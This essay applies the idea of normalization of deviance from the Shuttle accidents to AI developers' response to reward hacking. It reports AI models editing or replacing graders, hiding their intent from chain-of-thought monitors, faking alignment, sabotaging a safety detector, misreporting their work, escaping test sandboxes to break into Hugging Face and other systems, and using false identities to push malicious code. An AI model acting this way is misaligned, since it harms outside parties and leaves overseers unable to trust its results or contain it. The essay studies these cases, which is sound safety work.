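| Normalization of deviance | The official standard of acceptable performance | Paperwork in order, with limits that loosen through formal reviews |
| Fine-tuning | The margin of safety | Cuts in cost or effort that follow a run of success |
| Migration | Everyday working methods | Faster change when budgets and deadlines tighten |
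| Practical drift | Local practice | Rules that stay the same on paper while people stop following them |

By this test, different parts of the Columbia story support different theories. NASA accepted the foam through formal reviews, as Vaughan would expect. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributes cuts in inspections and safety staff to the drive for efficiency, which fits Rasmussen's theory and perhaps Starbuck and Milliken's. During the flight, the Mission Management Team skipped most of its required daily meetings because the program had decided it did not need them. This is practical drift, which Vaughan's definition of normalization would not cover unless someone had officially changed the rule.

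The foam shedding fits Rasmussen's account poorly, because its rate did not steadily increase. Schedule pressure may still have weakened NASA's response to the foam, as the Board inferred from the handling of STS-112.

Comparing NASA with another organization could help separate Vaughan's explanation from Rasmussen's, but only if the two organizations differ in just one of the factors involved. The Navy began its SUBSAFE program two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. SUBSAFE grants few waivers, and a program manager needs approval to adjust a requirement from both the office that owns it and the office that checks compliance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasts this with NASA, where waivers were easier to get. But SUBSAFE is also relatively immune to budget pressure, so its good record could be due to strict approvals, as Vaughan's theory would suggest, or to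 the lack of pressure, as Rasmussen's would.

A better test would follow many recurring faults inside one organization, including those that never led to an accident. Researchers would record each change in a limit or a label, then check whether it followed a formal review, a run of successes or a new deadline. People who did not know the outcomes would classify the evidence. NASA's problem database could not have supported such a study of foam because it omitted many of the strikes.

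### Evidence from outside NASA

The evidence from other fields is weaker than the popularity of the phrase suggests. In medicine, the AHRQ PSNet summary of Vaughan's book especially recommends it to people whose organizations have had a prominent adverse event. These readers may well recognize their workplace in the book, but they would be reading it after the harm, when the label is easiest to apply.

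Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied airlines systematically, and their results agree with Vaughan's view of weak signals. But they tested whether airlines learned from near misses, not whether the airlines had relaxed their standards. The same results would follow if airlines paid less attention to minor events. The near-miss experiments are also limited evidence for Vaughan's theory, because they measured individual choices and the theory is about organizations.

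Turner's collection of industrial disasters is broader than the two Shuttle cases, but it has no comparison group. Together, these studies make parts of the mechanism plausible, but none estimates how often organizations normalize a fault or how much doing so raises the risk of an accident.

### Recognizing it before an accident

An observer can identify normalization without predicting an accident, because the evidence is in documents that exist beforehand, provided the organization has kept its original requirements. The Navy's nuclear reactor program records the reasons behind every technical requirement, so a later engineer can see what would be lost by waiving one. At NASA, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found many hazard reports that relied on words such as "believed" or on experience from earlier flights.

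Five questions would have been useful at the review of October 2002:

- Does a written requirement forbid the event, and does it keep happening anyway?
- Do engineers know why it happens, as well as how much damage it has done so far?
- Does the case for continuing rely on tests of the present hazard, or on the fact that earlier flights came home?
- Has the event moved to a less demanding category without new evidence that it is safer?
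- Does the work continue while the deadline for a fix keeps moving?

The foam fails on the first four questions, and it failed on the last soon afterwards, when managers moved the deadline past Columbia's flight. The cracked flowliners also broke a requirement, but NASA stopped flying until it had dealt with them. The weak ring material on Columbia's launch day is a closer case, because managers waived a requirement but had an analysis to support the waiver. If they had used the same waiver for the next ten flights because the first ring held, the answer to the third question would have changed.

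These questions come from the accidents they are meant to detect, so it is no surprise that they flag the foam strikes. Someone would need to test them on a random sample of waivers and count how many they flag. If the results suggested that they would flag most of the 3,233 waivers, they would be useless for setting priorities.

A flagged item would probably not cause an accident, so grounding a fleet for each one would be excessive. It usually makes more sense to run the test that people skipped when they accepted the item. The Board did this in 2003 when it tested how well the wing panels withstood impacts. It thought that safety experts in a strong safety culture would have had the authority to run those tests before Columbia flew.

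## What is the record of reward hacking and similar misbehavior by AI systems?

Vaughan's account begins with people who notice that something has departed from its design. AI developers have often noticed one such departure, called reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in an unintended way, without doing the task its designers meant it to do. The record of reward hacking grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, as language models began to work as "agents" that run programs, use the internet and work for hours with little supervision.

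### Passing the tests by changing them

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. In coding tasks, the scoring program usually runs a set of tests.

Suppose a shop's programmer asks a model to repair a function that calculates the price of an order. Ten tests compare the function's results with the correct prices. Seven pass, but the three with discounted orders fail because the function applies the discount twice, so a $100 order with 10 percent off costs $81 instead of $90. The model can remove the extra deduction, and all ten tests will pass. Or it can edit the three failing tests to expect the wrong prices, changing $90 to $81, for example. All ten tests will then pass, but the shop will go on undercharging.

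The scoring program gives ten out of ten whether the model fixes the bug or changes the tests, so training strengthens both habits. Changing the tests is also less work, and it earns full marks even on bugs that the model cannot fix.

According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), models often stated their plans to reward hack in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Some wrote "Let's hack." A second model could read this reasoning and flag the hacks. But when researchers penalized the model for such thoughts, most of the misbehavior continued and the model hid its intent. A drop in detected hacking can therefore mean that a model hacks less or that its hacking is harder to detect.

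### What METR found in 2025

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found reward hacking while measuring what new models could do. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3. In a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the program that graded its work with one that always reported success. In another task, which required a fast routine, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it. It also disabled a step that the system needed for timing, so the routine seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

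METR's scores are not used in training, so o3 was not rewarded for a high one. According to METR, o3 learned to cheat in training and then cheated on tests that looked similar.

The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks, a rate more than 43 times as high. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to defeat and may have given o3 the idea. The RE-Bench tasks were also harder.

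METR's staff found the cases by looking for suspiciously high scores or by having another model read the transcripts, and then checked the flagged runs by hand. When they compared the two methods on runs from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found five hacks in total. The model reader caught four of them, and the search for high scores caught three, including the one the reader missed. METR warned that its counts might be far too low.

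Some cases were hard to classify. In one task, agents often wrote code to read an answer key that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because it thought training had probably instilled the habit, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether looking for nonexistent answers is cheating.

After o3 had produced its plan for the fast routine, METR also asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 hacked in most runs even when METR added instructions not to cheat. It hacked in 14 of 20 runs when METR presented the work as helping scientists whose research had real consequences.

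With only twenty runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about half to 85 percent. METR also thought the story about the scientists was contrived enough for o3 to see through it. METR had paid people to do its tasks too, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated in this way. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

### How the rates have moved

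Anthropic tests its Claude models on coding problems that have no honest solution and reports the results in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates for that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, with and without an instruction not to hack.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cheating in its cybersecurity tests and published the results in July 2026 as *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In these tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system. The rules specify which systems it may attack, and AISI classed any step outside them as cheating. AISI used another model to read the transcripts, so its rates are lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested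 by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives the rate for one. That rate matches the counts in *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*, a summary by the news aggregator ThreatCluster.

The newest figures come from the testing company Gray Swan (2026), which launched a public tracker of AI hazards on 1 December. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates for individual models.

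| Test | Model | Rate of hacking or cheating |
|---|---|---|
| METR, HCAST, 2025 | o3 | 0.7% |
| METR, RE-Bench, 2025 | o3 | about 30% |
| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0%; 37.5% when told not to |
| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5%; 20.0% when told not to |
| AISI, 475 cybersecurity runs, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 runs) |
| AISI, 475 cybersecurity runs, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% (37 runs) |
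| iAfrica, on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| iAfrica, on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| iAfrica, on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| iAfrica, on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Rates from different tests are not comparable. Claude Mythos Preview has a rate of 7.8 percent in one row and 37.5 percent in another, because a model given an impossible problem can only cheat or give up.

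Comparisons within one test are safer. Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6 on the impossible coding problems, and the gap was wider on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's screen. On those tasks, the rate was 24.0 percent for Opus 4.6 and 13.3 percent for Mythos Preview without an instruction not to hack, and 31.6 and 3.8 percent with one. Opus 4.6 thus hacked more often when told not to. The coding figures are all multiples of 2.5 percent, as they would be if Anthropic had made 40 attempts for each. In that case, the drop from 45.0 to 37.5 percent is only three attempts, which could easily be chance. Such figures also need checking, since Anthropic (2025) had to correct its published results on impossible tasks in the card for Claude 4.

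AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and attributed the differences between models to how developers had trained them. A comparison of two related models supports that explanation. In a conference paper that tested 13 models, summarized in Paper Notes' *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a sibling trained with much more reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent.

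The rates Gray Swan reports differ by a factor of almost 80 between models on the market at the same time, so capable models don't inevitably have high rates. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also does private testing for AI developers, and it worked with Nvidia to write 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. The tracker covers Nvidia's models.

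GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate of the models on Gray Swan's scenarios, but other results make that rate harder to interpret. OpenAI's card for the model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra. The two did about equally well on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Its low rate may mean that it hacks less, or that it recognized the scenarios as tests and behaved better, and the rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

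The models AISI tested often did not mention their cheating in the chain of thought. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026, METR could not complete its best-known measurement, the time horizon, for GPT-5.6 because the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and calculates the horizon from its successes and failures.

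METR (2026) ran these tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, but did not publish the rate. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

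| How METR scored a run with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | none given |

A strong model passes nearly all of METR's short tasks, so the estimate depends on a few long ones. Discarding the runs with cheating left several of those long tasks with no data. The middle interval therefore extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

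Neither of the other rules is clearly right. Scoring a run as a failure because the model stole the answer can understate its ability, since it might have been able to work the answer out, but scoring the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. The turbine blades Feynman described raised a similar question, because the engines' record depended on whether a crack counted as a failure. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

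OpenAI disclosed the behavior in its system card for GPT-5.6, where, as quoted by R&D World, it acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during its internal use of the model, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found this openness reassuring, because a developer that catches and reports crude cheating would probably also catch something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models showed much less of this cheating, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

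OpenAI had a right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Whether cheating spreads

Altering a test file does little harm, and METR called the cheating it saw in 2025 "relatively benign (if annoying)." In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also learns to misbehave elsewhere.

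The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment on a model that had so far been trained only on a large body of text. The researchers gave it hints about how to manipulate the scoring and trained it on real programming tasks, where it learned to cheat, as they expected. They then examined its behavior in situations unrelated to scoring.

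The model had begun to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals, and pretend to share its developers' aims, though the researchers had not trained it to do any of this. In one sample of its reasoning, it planned to tell a user that it wanted to help people, because admitting its goal of hacking Anthropic's servers would get it shut down. It also produced a weaker tool for detecting misbehavior, again without being trained to, when the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself.

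Ordinary safety training, in which people rate the model's answers, only partly worked. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on programming tasks, so a tester who only chatted with it would have missed the problem.

The researchers then changed the instructions they gave the model during training. When the instructions strictly forbade reward hacking, the model misbehaved more elsewhere. When the instructions allowed it, the model still learned to hack, but its wider misbehavior fell sharply. The proposed explanation is that a model trained to hack against instructions learns a general lesson, roughly to do what it has been told not to do, while a model trained to hack with permission learns only to hack.

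This does not conflict with Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview hacked less when told not to. The model received those instructions in a test after training, and they affected only what it did on that task. In the study, the instructions were part of the training that shaped the model.

The study shows that cheating can spread, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in commercial models. The researchers gave the model hints so that it would learn to cheat, whereas developers normally try to close loopholes. In a separate study of the same remedy, Anthropic found that it was hard to predict which wording would work and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses the remedy.

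### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to have internet access.

In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI says that agents got onto the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also attacked one other outside service. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or its products. Most of the activity came from a research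 model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were looking for solutions to the exercises and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold them, as Fortune (2026) also reports. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the breach, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. The motive was much the same as when o3 looked up the answer that the scoring system had calculated, but this time the answers were on someone else's computers.

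Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to the breach the next day and told Hugging Face.

Signs had appeared as early as May, when agents in OpenAI's training runs received impossible tasks that required files from the internet, which they couldn't reach. They tried to get out, and some began to leave notes for one another in a shared store of software. One note asked any agent that found a missing file to upload it. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the software store, and on 4 July their activity put it out of service. OpenAI took the store offline, made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before agents got out again.

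OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the breach a failure of alignment (the effort to make a model pursue its developers' aims) as much as of security. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, analyzed the agents' behavior independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of May and June is therefore mainly OpenAI's own.

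### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI had an incident of its own two weeks later. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions.

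In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's human maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and planted instructions intended for other AI systems. One agent left messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

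The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test. AISI's security staff noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in a combined 44 runs. By the method used for the Shuttle's safe flights, 44 clean runs rule out only a rate above 6.6 percent, and that calculation treats five different models as one.

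Even the 21 percent is doubtful as a rate, because the runs were not independent. AISI says most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity, and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. That mistake can't be the full explanation, since agents sometimes went out of bounds when they had everything they needed.

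The agents did not break out of their isolated environment, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes. AISI had given them internet access and had not told them to leave real people alone. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit the judgment quickly enough. It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 knowingly deceived real people. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognized that its targets were real.

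### Ordinary use

These rates don't show how likely a model is to cheat an ordinary customer. Testers choose tasks at the limit of a model's ability, and reward hacking is most common when a task is hard or impossible. They also switch off filters that a customer's model would have. AISI wrote that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and OpenAI maintains that its product safeguards would have flagged what its agents did to Hugging Face as unsafe.

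The evaluations could also understate the problem. An evaluator reads transcripts and looks for cheating, but the shop's programmer may see only that ten tests have passed. METR noted that the hacks of 2025 usually produced programs that failed in obvious ways. Customers would be less likely to notice subtler hacks, and so less likely to complain about them.

The evidence from deployed models is thin and comes mostly from developers. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the most common failures in deployed models are simple deceptions, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. It also reports that GPT-5 was meaningfully better than earlier models in this respect, though not perfect.

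In September 2026, OpenAI also disclosed more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists these alongside other incidents, including break-ins at Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum. The images belonged to real users, so the harm extended beyond a test, even if the agents were in training at the time. The right response depends on how often this happened, but Engadget doesn't give the total number of tasks.

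## Are AI developers coming to accept misbehavior they once treated as a warning?

AI developers have measured reward hacking and published the figures. Whether they are coming to accept it depends on how they described the behavior afterward, what they fixed, and whether they kept releasing models.

### Who has made the comparison

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, shared on 10 December 2025. Rehberger describes how companies trust the output of language models even though it is unreliable. An attacker can make it worse by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model will read. Companies still let models take actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they gradually drop human checks, reasoning that "it worked last time."

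This describes complacency among vendors and their customers well, but it concerns reward hacking only indirectly. Willison also uses "normalization of deviance" in its looser sense, to mean ignoring safety protocols.

Two former OpenAI employees come closer. David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that its culture was broken. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher, agreed with him. Zvi quotes both in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Brundage accepts that some things can be learned only from experience, but he objects to releasing models with "already-known flaws" when this teaches nobody anything and only speeds up the release. GPT-5.6 may be an example, since OpenAI released it with a system card disclosing that the model had cheated and invented research results. Neither man uses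 Vaughan's phrase in the passages Zvi quotes.

The most direct sign of acceptance is a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The commenter, who had worked on a study of how models learn to exploit the programs that score them, reported a surprising number of conversations at several developers along the lines of "well why is reward seeking even bad." This is one person's recollection, and the question is a fair one for a researcher to ask. The commenter's answer was that a model trained to chase rewards will behave badly in situations unlike its training. But NASA's engineers also asked reasonable questions about eroded O-rings, and their answers allowed the flights to continue.

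The foam case suggests six markers to look for.

| Marker | What happened with the foam |
|---|---|
| A stated standard is breached | The specification forbade shedding, and the tank shed foam on most flights |
| The formal label gets milder | Managers declined to call the STS-112 loss an In-Flight Anomaly |
| Repairs replace a cure | Technicians fixed the tiles, and the ramps kept losing foam |
| Past success becomes the argument | Managers cited 112 flights without serious foam damage |
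| Trend data are missing | NASA had no usable picture of the left ramp on 41 of 113 flights |
| The burden of proof is reversed | Engineers had to prove a "mandatory need" before they could get photographs |

### A standard to breach

NASA's rule for the tank allowed no debris apart from normal wear, but AI developers have no equivalent rule for reward hacking. Anthropic reported that one model cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, and no binding specification sets a limit on that rate. Showing that a developer has lowered its standard for cheating on tests would therefore require first establishing what the standard was.

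The standard is clearer for containment, since OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have internet access. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes an OpenAI agent's written reasoning that an attack on outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope." The agent went ahead anyway, reasoning that the task was impossible and that its "peers" were doing the same.

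Developers also set standards for their own conduct, and Anthropic has relaxed one of them. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, and removed a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

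Anthropic formally loosened a limit, as Vaughan's theory would predict, but it did so differently from NASA. NASA kept its debris rule but stopped applying it, whereas Anthropic changed its rule publicly and cited its competitors, not new evidence that the danger was smaller. Even so, Anthropic can now develop a model without adequate safeguards and still comply with its own policy, so nobody would have a breach to report.

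### Milder words

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* lists things that models sometimes do to complete hard tasks, such as deleting files, using access keys they should not use, and violating security boundaries. Anthropic calls this "overeagerness," which makes it sound like too much of a good quality. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy admitted to being one of the people at AI companies who sometimes call current systems "pretty aligned."

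OpenAI's agents also interacted with several US government websites in ways the company had not anticipated. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI did not consider any of these actions breaches.

Other labels have become more severe. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low." The Indian Express reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot" for itself and "for the world." NASA's labels for foam mostly became less severe, except for the out-of-family ruling after STS-87.

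A word in a system card also matters less than a NASA label, which determined what engineers had to do before the next launch. A better test is whether behavior that once held up a release still does. OpenAI reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September over deceptive behavior. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI's own system card showed that this model left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra had. The two kinds of behavior may differ greatly in severity, but if OpenAI draws a line between them when deciding what to release, it matters where that line is and whether it moves for the next model.

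### Repairing the damage

In July OpenAI repaired its software store and resumed testing, and agents got out again a day later. Robinson complains that OpenAI generally works this way, fixing problems as they emerge. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he also cited an automatic shutdown that failed to stop a rogue agent.

A better sandbox (the closed environment in which developers test a model) protects outsiders but doesn't remove the tendency that led the agents to look for a way out. Robinson doubts that anyone could remove it today. He told an interviewer that alignment is a science problem, and that developers have the resources but "don't know how." If he is right, developers are like the tank engineers, who poked vent holes in the foam for years without knowing why it came off.

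There is some evidence that Anthropic has tried to address a cause of the misbehavior. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, it paused its riskiest reinforcement learning and planned a review by METR. The post also quotes a secondhand report from people in the data industry that Anthropic had stopped buying some training tasks from outside vendors because many such tasks are badly built. Better tasks would deal with the source of the problem.

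Acemoglu blames narrow measures of success, such as task completion and user approval, for producing models that cheat, hide things and flatter people. He recommends simpler measures and models built for particular fields.

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* suggests that a developer should close a case only after withdrawing the access the agent had gained, inspecting the environment, reproducing the original failure where that is safe, and showing that the new controls hold up against a similar challenge. NASA had no such test for foam. But a developer could pass this test with a model that is just as inclined to break out of its environment, if the new controls are good enough.

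### Nothing bad has happened yet

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment." It releases a system, watches what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards. Brundage now regrets helping to popularize the idea. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that Brundage shouldn't, because iterative deployment had been "a massive success," and that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through it.

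The reply includes an argument from past success, but it also expresses a willingness to stop, which was absent from the foam reviews. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, rejected the argument, writing that practices that had worked for the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

Commentators outside the companies have made the argument more bluntly. AI Central's *Profitable Panic* says that each recent incident "deflated" on inspection. In one of its examples, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. The tip did no harm because the police website's spam filter caught it. Anthropic had nothing to do with that filter, so relying on it is like relying on the antenna plate that happened to lie under the missing tile on STS-27R.

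On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of building it, from November to January. The delay is some evidence against complacency. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

### Counting the cases

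Estimates of the number of incidents vary enormously. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases between July and October 2026. He counts more than 80, about half of which reached an outside party. California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites 80 incidents at that company alone, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails, most of which are not public.

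The largest figure comes from internal tests, some of which the companies set up to provoke such behavior, so it isn't a count of accidents. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the problem is growing without agreed definitions and knowing how many runs produced the incidents. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable ones do so in more sophisticated ways. AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of cheating. Both could be right, because a model can cheat in more sophisticated ways without cheating more often.

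Some incidents also took months to come to light. The tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm that a Gemini model had breached three companies. Organizations typically keep their logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Australia would have had six days left to check its records, and the three companies' logs might already have been deleted.

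NASA had no film to review when a launch was too dark to photograph, whereas an AI developer can save the transcript of every run and search it again later. Much of the missing trend data therefore probably exists inside the companies. That data could become less reliable, though. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays claims from Axios's sources that some unreleased models conceal their reasoning or give misleading explanations that satisfy human monitors.

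### Who has to prove what

Outside investigators of AI incidents face a milder version of the problem Columbia's engineers had with the photographs, because the company under investigation often decides what they may look at. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs* argues that developers control both the scope of outside evaluations and how results are presented, and that the public is too lenient about it. For example, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to study only seven days of the Hugging Face affair, although agents had first got onto the internet in May.

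Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, also set a demanding test for slowing down. He told an interviewer that if the experiments had become unsafe "we have to shut the labs down," and called Amodei's concerns a "distraction." His point about legal liability is reasonable, but he leaves out the option the foam engineers wanted, which was to pause briefly and investigate.

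The companies' own proposals go in the opposite direction. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Meanwhile, Anthropic has adopted an experimental wait of 14 days, about a fifth as long. Fear of losing ground to rivals that don't wait at all would explain the gap.

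### Negligence or a warning

Experts disagree about what kind of failure these incidents were, and so about what taking them seriously would require. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe two camps. Many AI safety researchers see an alignment crisis, and expect agents to get better at hiding their reasoning and breakouts to become more common and more damaging. Cybersecurity practitioners mostly see companies that skipped basic precautions.

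The facts strongly support the case for negligence. Some of Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. AISI's test setup had similar gaps. O'Brien (2026) concludes in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that the breakouts show "evaluation flaws, not rogue models."

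But weak security doesn't explain why an agent takes advantage of it. AISI's agents sometimes went out of bounds when they already had everything they needed for the task, and the OpenAI agent that Acemoglu quotes had noted that it was exceeding its scope. Better security would have stopped these agents, but they would still have attempted the same things.

Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They think OpenAI was at fault for the Hugging Face intrusion because known methods would have prevented it. But they think controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs research, usable tools and changes in how companies are run. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do. According to the Indian Express, the incidents led them to revise some of their earlier views because companies had neglected basic controls more than they expected. They still do not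 think people are losing control, because the agents were working on assigned tasks, humans could intervene, and there is little evidence that the agents have lasting goals of their own.

The alarm would be more justified if agents began to defeat serious attempts to contain them or resisted being stopped. The failed shutdown that Robinson mentions might be such a case, or the switch might have been badly built.

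The Shuttle had a similar pair of faults. Its designers accepted a fragile heat shield because the tank was not supposed to shed foam, and managers later accepted the foam loss because technicians could repair the heat shield. An AI developer could make the same mistake by tolerating a weak sandbox because its models usually behave, and tolerating cheating because the models are in a sandbox. People who blame only security, or only alignment, make this mistake easier.

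Descriptions of the incidents can also shift blame. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that words such as "rogue" and "scheming" imply intentions that the behavior may not support. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told the Indian Express that companies call their systems autonomous when the harm is spectacular and mere tools when it is mundane. Either way, she says, responsibility moves away from the company.

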